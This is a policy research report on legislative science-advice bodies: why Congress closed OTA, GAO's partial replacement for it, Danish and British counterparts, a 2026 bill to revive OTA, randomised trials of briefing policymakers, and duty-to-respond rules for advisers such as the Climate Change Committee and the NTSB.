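Comparing Congress before and after 1995 can't isolate the effect of losing OTA, because other things changed that year too. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman, 2020), which argues for a new office, shows that the same budget act also cut many of Congress's other advisers. Between 1994 and 1996, House committee staff fell by a third, from 1,947 to 1,306. GAO, the audit agency, lost a fifth of its staff, and the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions and writes briefings, lost an eighth. If members understood technology less well in 2000 than in 1990, any of these cuts could be the reason.

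A fairer test would compare committees that relied on OTA with committees that seldom used it:

effect of closure = (users after − users before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the committees that regularly used the office drew on technical studies in 40% of their reports before it closed and 25% afterward, while the other committees went from 20% to 12%. The regular users' 15-point drop would overstate the effect of the closure, because the other committees dropped 8 points without losing an adviser they used. The estimated effect is the difference, 7 points. This estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the closure, which is doubtful because the staff cuts fell unevenly.

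Nobody seems to have made this comparison for OTA. The closures are therefore better evidence about why offices survive than about what they achieve.

### OTA's board and its troubled first years

A board of six senators and six representatives governed OTA, with three members from each party in each chamber. The chair passed between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The director sat on the board without a vote, and the board could dismiss the director before the end of a six-year term. Neither party could outvote the other, but individual members could still treat the office as their own.

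By 1977, board members had their own aides working inside the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), according to Erica Goldman's history for the Federation of American Scientists. The founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the office over. Congress also capped OTA at 130 employees for 1978, after it had 151 staff in the 1977 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020).

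The board then stopped hiring staff and choosing the members of expert panels. John Gibbons took over as director in 1979 and tried to keep OTA out of disputes between the parties, though he had to defend its paper on missile defence against the Pentagon in 1984. By 1988 an Associated Press headline was calling OTA a "nonpartisan player", but that April the Republican senator Jesse Helms called its work on missile defence "both pernicious and distorted".

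OTA's reputation improved after the board stepped back, which suggests that the distance helped. But Gibbons became director at about the same time, and a good director might have improved OTA's reputation under the old arrangement too.

### How Congress closed OTA

OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995 ($33.4 million in 2019 prices). Congress allowed it 143 permanent employees, and contractors brought the total to about 200. The office cost less than 1% of what Congress spent on the legislative branch.

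In November 1994 Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years, after promising to cut committee staff by a third. The House appropriations committee then proposed to end OTA's funding and leave any essential work to other agencies, universities and private bodies. Amo Houghton, a Republican and former head of the glassmaker Corning, tried to save most of the office by moving it into the Congressional Research Service. His amendment would have cut OTA's budget from $22 million to $15 million and its staff by 50 of 190 jobs.

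The House adopted the amendment, but the Senate appropriations committee objected that a merger would harm the research service. James Billington, who ran the service's parent body as Librarian of Congress, also opposed the plan. The final bill closed OTA. President Clinton vetoed the bill in October 1995, but only because he thought Congress should not fund itself before the rest of the government. Congress then passed an identical bill, which he signed on 19 November.

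OTA received $3.6 million to shut down. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so the office still exists in law but has no money, staff or board.

Only the senators on OTA's board were serving during this fight. The House had not appointed its six members, half the board, for the new Congress, so OTA lacked the representatives with the clearest duty to speak for it.

### Testing the explanations for the closure

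Many Republicans thought that OTA leaned to the left. They resented its reports on missile defence, and in 1993 OTA's staff found that the office's policy options may have favoured federal intervention over market solutions. But opinion in 1995 didn't divide neatly by party. The Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Ted Stevens defended the office, while the Democrat Harry Reid called it "a luxury". Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the bill in the House, told members that OTA had "done a good job".

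Packard may just have been polite. The timing is stronger evidence that hostility was not the main cause. Republicans controlled the Senate from 1981 to 1987, through the worst of the dispute over missile defence, and Congress kept funding OTA. Dislike of its reports probably left it with fewer defenders, but that dislike was about a decade old by 1995.

The Republicans' desire to make a symbolic cut explains the timing better. The new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, was looking for an agency to eliminate so that Republicans would have the moral authority to make deeper cuts in the executive branch. David Mason of the Heritage Foundation made this argument to the House appropriations committee in April 1995, but also said that OTA did "good work and useful work". Heritage had published a long attack on OTA's missile defence paper in 1984, so Mason had no obvious reason to hide a complaint about bias.

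The numbers also suggest that Congress wanted a symbol more than the savings. GAO lost 895 staff between 1994 and 1996, more than six times OTA's permanent workforce, and survived. Cutting the larger agencies slightly further would have saved as much as closing OTA did. The same year it closed OTA, Congress ended funding for another small advisory body, the Administrative Conference of the United States. The wish for a symbol would explain why Republicans wanted to close something, but it doesn't explain why they chose OTA.

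The most common complaint about OTA, from friends as well as critics, is that its reports were slow. Robert Walker, a Republican former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that too many reports "came well after the decisions had been made". However, OTA had been slow for most of its existence, and in its early years critics had complained that it produced too many short studies. Packard's main charge in 1995 was that OTA duplicated the work of other agencies.

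Slowness looks like a minor cause, though it may have discouraged some members from using the office. If members had mainly wanted faster assessments, they would probably have ordered some elsewhere. Congress did turn to the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory bodies, but its use of them soon fell back to the earlier level. GAO did not publish its first trial assessment until 2002.

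Goldman thinks OTA closed because "too few members ever used it". This is more convincing if it means that few members could request a study than if it means that nobody wanted the reports, which seems wrong because OTA received many more requests than it could accept. Under the 1972 Act, only committee chairs, the board and the director could start a study, so an ordinary member needed a chair's help. When the majority changed in January 1995, the chairs changed too, and OTA lost most of its regular clients at once. The new chairs also had their own budgets to defend.

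The backgrounds of OTA's defenders support this view. Grassley and Stevens had both served on its board, and Graves and Schuman note that its strongest Republican supporters were board members. They may have joined the board because they already valued technical advice, but they at least knew what Congress would lose if OTA closed.

The Congressional Budget Office also worked mainly for committees and had 218 staff in 1994, about as many as OTA with its contractors, yet it kept its staff through the cuts. This is probably because committees need its cost estimate for nearly every bill they approve, whereas no bill ever had to wait for OTA. An office can apparently survive with few users if they cannot do their work without it.

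Congress's rivalry with the president did not save OTA either. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) points out that OTA's founders wanted it to give Congress power as well as knowledge, because the executive branch had most of the experts. By that logic, a Republican Congress facing a Democratic president in 1995 should have valued the office.

The most plausible explanation combines two of these causes. Republican leaders needed a symbol, and OTA was the easiest choice because few members had used it and none had to. This is close to Bimber's view that OTA lacked a constituency. OTA had admirers in both parties because it was neutral, but too few to keep it open.

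### GAO as a partial replacement

In 2001 Congress told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment. Three senators asked for a study of border control technologies. GAO chose biometrics, which identify people by features such as fingerprints, after consulting congressional staff. It took advice from 35 outside experts at two meetings and reported in November 2002. Outside evaluators said that GAO "did a very good job" but warned that an audit agency had the wrong culture for this work. Auditors usually check a programme against an existing standard, but a new technology may not have one.

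Congress was slow to build on the trial. In 2004 Houghton and the Democrat Rush Holt proposed a permanent centre inside GAO with its own bipartisan board. Their bill never left committee, and the House rejected a separate proposal to give such a centre $30 million. Senate appropriators told GAO to accept only assessments that leaders in both chambers supported, which gave it an even narrower set of clients than OTA's. The 2008 budget made the work permanent and provided $2.5 million for it.

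Between 2002 and April 2020, GAO published 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year. OTA produced about 750 publications in just over two decades, although that total includes background papers and workshop proceedings. Congress has never given GAO a specific legal mandate for technology assessment. As of 2020, the work still depended on instructions attached to the annual budget, and those instructions did not mention it for the financial years 2011 to 2014.

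In January 2019 GAO announced a larger science and technology unit. It started with 49 staff, and GAO planned to expand it to as many as 140. There is one clear sign that the unit works faster than OTA did. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) reports that when Congress was debating the CHIPS Act, a $280 billion package to support American research and semiconductor factories, the unit compiled more than 70 policy options and briefed committees privately before it published a report. Legislators had the advice while they were still writing the bill. With so many options, some were bound to resemble the final Act, so a match between an option and the Act would be weak evidence of the unit's influence.

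Graves and Schuman welcomed the GAO unit but doubted that it could replace OTA. In 2020 slightly less than half of the unit's resources went to technology assessment. In practice GAO rarely takes requests from individual members, and few members feel that the unit belongs to them. GAO is also a large agency, and its other parts may resist work that departs from auditing. Graves and Schuman thought GAO well suited to judging federal programmes, but less suited to ethical questions or questions about how Congress should regulate private companies. Frontier AI raises both kinds of question. They proposed giving the unit its own budget line and hiring powers, and adding a small separate office for emerging technologies.

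In 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that Congress had asked for a study, instead recommended strengthening GAO and appointing a science adviser to help members use the information they already had. It did not evaluate whether to revive OTA, partly because Congress had long declined to do so. Michael McCord, a member of the study panel, said this history raised a serious question about whether support for a new office would last.

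The Academy also found that Congress had fewer people to read technical advice. Committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015, and the number of hearings fell by 63% between the Congresses of 1979–80 and 2015–16. But the staff of the House leadership more than doubled, from 112 in 1994 to 239 in 2016. A new office that worked mainly for committees, as OTA did, would advise people who now make fewer of the decisions.

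### Denmark's loss of funding and Britain's gain

The Danish Board of Technology began in 1986 and became permanent by law in 1995. Unlike OTA, it was known to the public, because it ran citizens' conferences and open debates as well as expert studies. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez had found that it offered the clearest European examples of assessments leading to political action. Even so, the state withdrew its grant in the 2012 budget, and parliament repealed the law it operated under. The board continued as a non-profit foundation funded by paid projects.

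The Danish board had arguably done more to change decisions than its European counterparts, but it lost its public funding within a decade of that finding. Its public visibility did not protect it either. One case cannot show that influence is dangerous, but it does show that influence does not guarantee survival. A study that treated survival as a sign of influence would have misjudged the Danish board.

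Becoming a foundation saved the organisation but changed who decides what it studies. A parliament can still commission work from it, but so can anyone else with a suitable project, and it may not study questions that nobody will pay for. This would be a poor fallback for an AI monitoring body, because the clients most able to pay for tests of frontier AI are the developers whose models it has to judge.

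POST started as a charity. Parliament funded it from 1992, at first for limited periods, and made it permanent only in 2001. Members could therefore read its briefings before deciding whether to pay for them, and could review the arrangement before making it permanent. Congress, by contrast, created OTA by law, and OTA had to find its users afterwards.

POST also spread its work more widely than OTA. Any member could receive its briefings, and hundreds had asked for all of them, whereas OTA's studies began with a few committee chairs. Many more members would therefore notice if POST closed. However, POST's history may exaggerate the benefits of moving inside Parliament, because Parliament adopted an office that some members already liked. A charity that members ignored would probably have closed without anyone counting it as a failed parliamentary office.

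### The attempt to rebuild OTA in 2026

Members of Congress have tried to revive OTA many times. In July 2019 a House committee on modernising Congress unanimously recommended it. A bill that September would have renamed the office, let any member request an assessment and put more emphasis on rapid work, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) summary *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*. The table draws on AIP for the later bills' co-sponsors and on Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) for the 2025 funding request.

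| Year | Proposal | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2004** | Assessment centre inside GAO | Members of both parties | Died in committee |
| **2019** | Bill to rename and revise OTA | House Democrats and one senator from each party | Did not advance |
| **2019** | $6 million to restart OTA | Passed by the House | Left out of the final budget |
| **2022** | Similar House bill | 31 Democratic co-sponsors, no Republicans | Did not advance |
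| **2023** | Similar bills in both chambers | 11 Democratic co-sponsors in the House, one Republican in the Senate | Did not advance |
| **2025** | Letter asking for $6 million | 34 House Democrats | OTA stayed closed |
| **2026** | H.R. 10946 | Four House Democrats and one Republican | Introduced on 29 October |

H.R. 10946, the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act, would rebuild OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, is the lead sponsor, joined by Democrats Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster and Republican Jay Obernolte. Foster argues in a joint statement that AI has made forward-looking, non-partisan advice more important than ever (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026).

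Under the bill, the revived office would have to answer questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). It would report on major trends in science and technology, and coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating their work. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave for up to a year from universities, industry or research groups. The bill does not specify an amount of funding.

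As of 2 November 2026, the sponsors had introduced the bill but it had gone no further. If Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends on 3 January 2027, they will have to reintroduce it. In July 2026 the federal National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published a rival draft bill, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*. It would create a congressional science adviser who would direct questions to existing agencies and do extra research only where none of them could help. This is close to what the National Academy of Public Administration proposed in 2019, and it would probably be easier to defend against the charge that it duplicates existing work.

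The two-week deadline responds to the complaint that OTA was slow. It could also bring in more requests, because a member who gets a useful answer in two weeks has a reason to come back. But the Congressional Research Service already answers members' questions quickly, so these short answers would be the part of the new office's work most open to Packard's old objection. Two weeks is also too short for original testing or for a study like OTA's on polygraphs, which took nine months. Unless the office set aside time for longer work, its short answers would have little new research behind them.

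Staff on leave from other jobs would bring recent knowledge, which matters in a field that changes as fast as AI. But many would be gone before a study of OTA's usual length was finished, and the office would have to keep training replacements. Someone on leave from an AI company might also be assessing a future employer's products. Strict rules on which studies they could join would reduce that risk, but would also keep some of the best-informed people away from the subjects they know best.

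The bill does less to address partisanship. A new name may help by giving members who once opposed OTA an excuse to change their minds, as Graves and Schuman suggest. Obernolte's support is also an improvement, since the House bills of 2022 and 2023 had no Republican co-sponsors, but one Republican offers little protection if his party wants to cut spending.

Nothing announced about the bill would prevent another symbolic cut. Recent campaigners have asked for $6 million, less than a fifth of OTA's last full budget in 2019 prices. An office of that size would again be easy to abolish, and committees could still pass their bills without consulting it.

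## Randomised trials of giving research to policymakers

When researchers decide by lot which politicians receive advice, the politicians who miss out show what would have happened without it. This solves a problem that closures and case histories cannot. Legislators who ask for advice may already be readier to act than their colleagues, but a lottery takes no account of that. In large enough groups, the two sides will be alike on average before the advice arrives, even in ways nobody has thought to measure, so

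average effect = average outcome with advice − average outcome without it

A trial can show that briefings raised support for bills without showing which members they persuaded. Even with random assignment, small groups may differ by chance, so each result needs a margin of error.

### Meetings and briefings for legislators

Crowley, Scott and colleagues ran what they describe as the first trial of this kind with the US Congress, reported in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021). They randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to a service that matched staff with researchers or to a control group that received publicly available research materials. In the service group, a trained associate asked staff what they were working on in child and family policy, then arranged meetings with researchers in that field. Staff could ask the researchers for fact sheets, testimony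 or comments on a draft bill.

About six months after the first survey, staff in the service group rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues than the control group did (p = 0.04; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time). The groups did not differ detectably in how much they valued research for making decisions directly or for defending a position. The team also read the 405 bills on children and families that the offices introduced in six months, and found language about research in 108 of them. Crowley and colleagues report that "23.30% more" service offices than control offices introduced at least one such bill.

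They give no margin of error for that figure and do not say whether it means percentage points. Overall, 65% of offices introduced such a bill. If the two groups were equal in size, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 10 points (√(0.65 × 0.35 × (1/48 + 1/48))). A gap of 23 points would have a 95% range of about 4 to 42 points. If the service group's share was instead 23% larger than the control group's, the gap would be only about 14 points and the range would include zero. The coding was also generous, since a bill that only called for a new study counted as using research.

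Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, tested advice on particular bills. Working for a state legislature's Veterans Caucus, a cross-party group, he offered each of 76 legislators one-to-one briefings on four veterans' bills, drawn at random from 16 pending, and used the other 12 for comparison. A member who liked every veterans' bill would therefore raise support for both groups of bills. Each briefing covered the problem, the current law, the proposed change and its cost, and Zelizer told members that the caucus had not endorsed the bill.

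Members co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95% range 1.1 to 9.6). The briefings had the most effect on members who usually supported the sponsor's bills. They made it easier for members to act on their existing leanings but did little to win over opponents.

One bill contained a serious drafting error, which the briefings pointed out. In the floor vote, 93% of members who had not been briefed on the bill supported it, and support was 17 points lower among those who had. Because the advice was a warning, this case is closer to a monitoring body's work than anything else in these trials. But the estimated 17-point difference has a standard error of 9 points, and Zelizer chose to analyse this bill separately only after it had proved contentious.

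### A policy that mayors adopted

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested whether advice changed what governments did. At a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected Brazilian mayors, they invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A local presenter described the letters, reported how much they had raised payments in earlier trials and handed out a short brief. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they used such reminders.

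Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. Comparing them with everyone else would have brought back the original problem, since younger and college-educated mayors were more likely to attend. Hjort and colleagues instead compared all the invited mayors with all the others and scaled up the result:

effect of attending = (adoption if invited − adoption if not) ÷ (attendance if invited − attendance if not)

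Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 32%. Since most invited mayors stayed away, the invitation itself must have raised adoption by only about 4 points. The 10.3-point estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so its 95% range runs from roughly zero to 21. It also assumes that the invitation had no effect on mayors who skipped the session, although the team later emailed them a link to the brief.

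Tax officials in the invited municipalities also held more accurate beliefs about the letters, which suggests that mayors passed the information on. But Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that some mayors simply learned that such letters existed, or that a recommendation alone would have worked as well. They chose the letters partly because they were cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously sensitive.

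### Emails and written briefs

Offices cannot meet every legislator, so the effect of written material matters too. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 4,050 US state legislators on health committees during the COVID-19 pandemic. The team sent a random three-quarters of them, and their staff, up to 75 emails with researchers' fact sheets over 13 months. Those legislators wrote 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that contained research language than the rest did (95% range 4% to 48%). This was 789 extra posts, or about one for every four legislators on the mailing list. The team counted posts by searching for set phrases and could not check whether the posts were accurate, so a post that misquoted a study would also have counted.

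*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes a trial on AI in which Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators in late 2021. Some emails offered expert information and others told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. A control group received only background on the think tank. The journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Engagement meant clicking a link or signing up for a webinar, so the trial measured attention rather than changes of view. It still suggests that an AI monitoring body cannot rely on technical authority to get its findings noticed.

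The format of a brief may matter less than advisers hope. In *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, Dodson, Parks and colleagues (2024) gave 331 local US policymakers one of four briefs on how zoning rules could help prevent obesity. The briefs used plain text, a story, accessible figures showing risks, or both the story and the figures. Readers rated no version significantly higher than the others, and 42% thought they were likely to use the one they saw. Every group received a brief, so the trial cannot show whether any version changed what policymakers did. The trial also began with 7,950 invitations, and the few who replied were probably keener than most on reading briefs.

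### Whether policymakers want the evidence

Hjort and colleagues measured demand for research in a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials. On average, the officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 to learn the result of one study of early childhood programmes. They then moved their estimates towards the result, though about a quarter did not change theirs. They gave more weight to larger studies, but no more to studies from poorer countries than to American ones. By contrast, Nakajima (2021) found in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers* that US education officials preferred studies from places like their own.

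Training may increase politicians' demand for evidence. *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking* (Pereira and Zelizer, 2026) reports a trial that assigned 150 local politicians in Germany, Switzerland and Britain to one of two two-hour courses. One taught them to use evidence and the other to organise citizens' assemblies. The politicians chose a date without knowing which course they would get, so interest in evidence could not affect who took the evidence course. That course improved statistical literacy and willingness to pay for evidence, but political constraints still shaped how politicians used evidence. The trial's public registration gives no effect sizes. It dates from July 2026, 18 months after the trial ended, so it does not show that the researchers chose their outcomes in advance.

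Other attempts to raise interest have failed or backfired. In Guedes-Neto's *Bureaucratic Interest in Academic Evidence*, researchers invited nearly 9,000 national officials in Peru, India and Tanzania to training on a website that summarises trials. Officials who heard that colleagues had already shown interest became less interested, perhaps because they felt someone else could do the reading. In a field experiment in Kalla's *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (2018), most state legislators did not care to learn what their constituents thought. Constituents' opinions are a different kind of information from research, but the result suggests that politicians may not look at whatever an adviser offers.

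Unwelcome results may also reduce demand for further testing. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* describes a study of how policymakers responded when a trial found that a widely used programme did not work. They had been too optimistic and lowered their estimates, but then wanted fewer experiments. An AI monitoring body that kept finding hazards could get the same reaction, which is a reason not to let the recipients of its findings decide whether testing continues.

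| Trial | Participants | What the treated group received | Outcome | Effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Crowley and colleagues** | 96 congressional offices | Meetings with matched researchers | Introducing a bill with research language | 23% more offices | Not given |
| **Zelizer** | 76 state legislators | One-to-one briefings on random bills | Co-sponsoring a bill | +5.4 points | 1.1 to 9.6 |
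| **Hjort and colleagues** | 1,818 mayors | Invitation to a 45-minute session | Using tax reminders | +10.3 points for attending | About 0 to 21 |
| **Scott and colleagues** | 4,050 state legislators | Up to 75 emails | COVID-19 posts with research language | +24% | 4% to 48% |
| **Schiff and Schiff** | About 7,300 state legislators | One email on AI | Clicks and webinar sign-ups | +28% for expert information | Not given |
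| **Dodson and colleagues** | 331 local policymakers | One of four briefs | Ratings and intention to use | No version clearly better | – |
| **Pereira and Zelizer** | 150 local politicians | Two-hour course | Literacy and demand for evidence | Both rose | Not given |

### What the trials leave out

These trials tested a meeting, a course or an email, often from people the recipients had just met. None tested an assessment office, which a legislature may deal with for decades. Over that time, members may come to trust the office, making each briefing more effective, or they may become so used to it that they stop reading its work.

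Researchers can randomise organisations, but they rarely have enough of them. An Australian trial, described by Anna Williamson in the *Proceedings of the 3rd Biennial Conference of the Society for Implementation Research* (2015), introduced a programme to help six health policy agencies use research. If a researcher gave assessment offices to three of six parliaments by lot, there would be only 20 ways to choose the three. Even if those three later outperformed the others on every measure, there would have been a one in 20 chance of that result if the offices had no effect.

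The trials also covered unusually uncontroversial issues. None of the 579 registered lobbyists in Zelizer's state represented veterans, and he kept to issues with support in both parties because an experiment that altered a disputed law could harm the public. Reminder letters even bring money into a mayor's own budget. Other researchers who want politicians' cooperation probably make similar choices. Limits on frontier AI would cost powerful companies money, and those companies would send their own experts to the same legislators. The trials are therefore better read as evidence of what advice can do when hardly anyone argues against it.

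Officials who know that a policy works may still not choose it. In *Scaling Charitable Incentives*, Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa (2025) asked Japanese local officials and company employees about schemes that reward walking with donations to charity. In hypothetical choices between policies, policymakers valued other outcomes as well as the increase in steps. Similarly, an accurate report on one risk of an AI model may be only a small part of a decision to restrict it.

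### Timing, contact and the other evidence

None of these trials randomised the timing of advice. Crowley's team asked offices what they were already working on, Zelizer briefed members on pending bills, and Hjort's team reached mayors just before their terms began. The results fit the theory that advice must arrive when policymakers are making a decision, but testing it would require a group that received the same advice at a worse time. Zelizer did find a hint that timing matters. Members who shared an office with someone he had briefed also became more likely to support a bill, but only if it reached the floor. They seem to have consulted their officemates when they had to vote.

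Personal contact produced the clearest changes in what legislators did, although the trials with meetings also differed from the email trials in subject, audience and outcome. Contact alone is probably not enough. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in two states between 2016 and 2018, in which a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate public advocate or professional lobbyists did. This result supports the case for neutral advisers inside a legislature, such as POST, more directly than the offices' own accounts do.

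The effect of advice is harder to separate from policymakers' existing demand for it. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that ten congressional offices made 79 requests for evidence in a pilot of Crowley's service, so these offices clearly wanted help. The later trial also recruited offices through meetings about their needs, so its results may not extend to offices that would have refused a meeting. This is less of a concern with Zelizer's sample, because all 76 legislators he approached agreed to a briefing.

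The trials broadly support the survey finding that politicians find research useful, but the effects are much smaller than the near-unanimous approval at Westminster might suggest. Zelizer's briefings raised co-sponsorship by five points, yet most members still did not co-sponsor most of the bills on which they were briefed. The case histories cover situations that trials could not safely test. Zelizer found that briefings mostly help members act on existing leanings, which could help explain why Congress followed OTA's findings on lie detectors for private employers but not for intelligence agencies.

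## Advisory bodies that decision-makers must answer

The politicians in these trials didn't have to do anything with the advice they received, and neither do most people who read a technology assessment. A minister can ignore a POST briefing without breaking a rule or having to explain why. Some advisory bodies have more leverage because the law requires a next step after they report their findings. Usually this is a duty to respond, which requires a decision-maker to answer a finding or recommendation, often by a deadline.

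A duty to respond leaves the decision with the minister but makes the advice harder to ignore. An official has to read it, find out what the department is doing about it and draft an answer. A minister who rejects the advice may have to give reasons, which opponents and journalists can challenge. The adviser also gets a written position and can check a year later whether the department has kept to it.

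### Climate advice to the British government

Britain's Climate Change Committee advises on greenhouse gas emissions and reports to Parliament on progress in cutting them. The government sets carbon budgets, which are five-year limits on emissions, after taking the committee's advice. If it sets a budget at a different level from the one the committee recommends, it must publish its reasons. The *Climate Change Act 2008* also requires ministers to "obtain, and take into account" the committee's advice before they change the target for 2050.

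The second part of the Act, *The Committee on Climate Change*, also requires the minister to answer the committee's annual progress reports. The minister must lay "a response to the points raised" before Parliament by 15 October of the same year. Ministers can extend the deadline by an order, which Parliament can reject.

The committee's advice on carbon budgets has a strong record. Zemo's *Government publishes response to Seventh Carbon Budget + receives approval from Parliament* (2026) reports that in 2026 the government accepted the committee's headline advice for 2038 to 2042, an emissions cut of about 87%, and Parliament voted it into law. Professor Grubb told MPs in November 2025 that carbon budgets were "definitely a major driving force" behind the review that led to the electricity market law of 2013 (transcript published by Beyond the Vote, 2025). This is one expert's account, but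 it is plausible because a binding limit gave ministers a reason to change how the country generated power.

The Climate Change Committee's more detailed recommendations have had less influence. Its *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) grades what each government in the UK did about the committee's earlier advice.

| Government | Good or moderate progress | Insufficient or no progress | Too early to judge | Total |
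|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK** | 21 | 21 | 1 | 43 |
| **Scotland** (January 2026) | 10 | 3 | 5 | 18 |
| **Wales** | 12 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| **Northern Ireland** | 4 | 14 | 0 | 18 |

*Response to progress reports*, a note on Northern Ireland's climate law, says that the responsible department must answer the committee within six months. Yet Northern Ireland made good or moderate progress on only 22% of the recommendations it received, compared with 75% in Wales. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the recommendations differ in difficulty and the committee grades the response to its own advice. Even so, such a wide gap suggests that a duty to answer explains little of what a government then does.

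### Answers that changed little

Ministers have not always responded by the usual legal deadline of 15 October. They answered the 2019 reports on that day, as Hansard (2019) records. The UK government's *Responding to the Climate Change Committee's (CCC) Annual Progress Report 2022 recommendations* (2023) came out on 30 March 2023, five and a half months after the usual deadline. The UK government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025) came out only two weeks after the deadline. Neither of these later responses was necessarily unlawful, because ministers may extend the deadline.

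The 2025 answer also shows that a government can meet the duty to respond without making enough progress on the recommendations. It set out action and plans in response to all 43 recommendations, according to the UK government's *Progress in reducing emissions* page. By the following May, the committee saw no progress on four and too little on 17. It complained that ministers had proposed no alternative in many of these areas.

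One of the four was a programme to cut emissions from public buildings. The government was ending its existing grant scheme, and the public-private partnerships it was considering instead were likely to pay for solar panels or energy efficiency rather than low-carbon heating. The government had answered Parliament without having a long-term plan for public buildings.

An open refusal may be more useful than an answer of this kind. In *Responding to the Climate Change Committee's (CCC) 2023 Annual Progress Report* (2023), the UK government rejected recommendations that it thought would force families into "costly and burdensome changes to their lifestyles", as Holder reported in *'We have to be realistic'*. Voters could see what the government had decided and why.

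Other parts of the Act have had more force. In a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025), an MP recalled that the High Court had twice ruled the previous government's climate plan unlawful. Those cases concerned the duty to have policies for meeting the carbon budgets. A court can test a plan against a number far more easily than it can judge whether a reply is good enough. Parliament can press ministers on what courts cannot easily judge. MPs called in the Climate Change Committee's chief executive to discuss its latest findings for the Environmental Audit Committee's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026) hearing that September.

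### Cost estimates that can hold up a bill

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes no policy recommendations. Its influence comes from its cost estimates, which can trigger procedural obstacles to a bill. A 1974 law requires these estimates, and Congress also sets itself limits on spending and deficits. If a bill would break one of these limits, a member can object to the chamber considering it, and in the Senate, overriding the objection usually takes 60 of the 100 votes.

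Sponsors therefore have a reason to rewrite an expensive bill before the vote. CBO probably has most of its effect through these rewrites, though no acceptance rate measures this. Other advisers also use its figures. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for 2025 uses a CBO estimate to value new limits on how states pay for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, at $191 billion over ten years.

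Congress can get round the procedure without breaking it. In 2025 Senate Republicans wanted to extend expiring tax cuts. CBO normally compares a bill with what would happen under existing law, and by that measure the bill containing the extension would add more than $3 trillion to deficits over ten years. The Republicans instead used a baseline that assumed the tax cuts would continue, so extending them appeared to cost almost nothing. CBO had done its job, but the limit no longer applied as its usual estimate implied it would. The influence of an adviser whose figures trigger a rule therefore also depends on who controls how those figures are calculated.

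### A written answer to accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and other transport accidents in the United States, but it cannot order anyone to make changes. The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* explains that the board can only "make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment".

The law nevertheless makes it hard for the Transportation Department to give a vague answer. According to the text on govinfo, the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing to each of the board's recommendations within 90 days, saying whether the department will adopt all of it, adopt part of it, or refuse. The reply must include a proposed timetable for anything adopted and detailed reasons for anything refused. The board must publish every recommendation and reply, and since 2024 it has had to do so in a free online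 database. The board keeps a recommendation marked as awaiting a response until it has enough information to judge the answer.

This duty is better designed than the British one because it applies to each recommendation separately and requires a date. Congress still had to reinforce it. A 2002 law required transport officials to "fully comply" with the duty on pipeline safety. In 2003 Congress ordered reports every two years on unresolved recommendations about 15-passenger vans, railway crossings and the medical certification of commercial drivers. If a report was more than 30 days late, the board had to tell the responsible committees. Congress probably added these rules because it was dissatisfied with the original replies.

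The board has previously reported an overall acceptance rate of about 80%. Publicity seems to give the department a reason to care about such figures. The US Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood Announces More NTSB Recommendations Completed in 2010* (2012) promoted the 2010 total as higher than in the previous five years. But the department can raise its total by completing the easy recommendations first. The law also requires replies only from the department, not from aircraft makers or airlines that receive recommendations. An AI monitoring body would face this gap more often, since private developers make most of the decisions it would want to change.

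### How GAO tracks its recommendations

GAO made 1,833 new recommendations in the 2025 financial year. The head of each agency that receives recommendations must report to Congress within 180 days on what the agency has done about them. GAO then checks progress itself, generally at least once a year, and publishes the status of each open recommendation.

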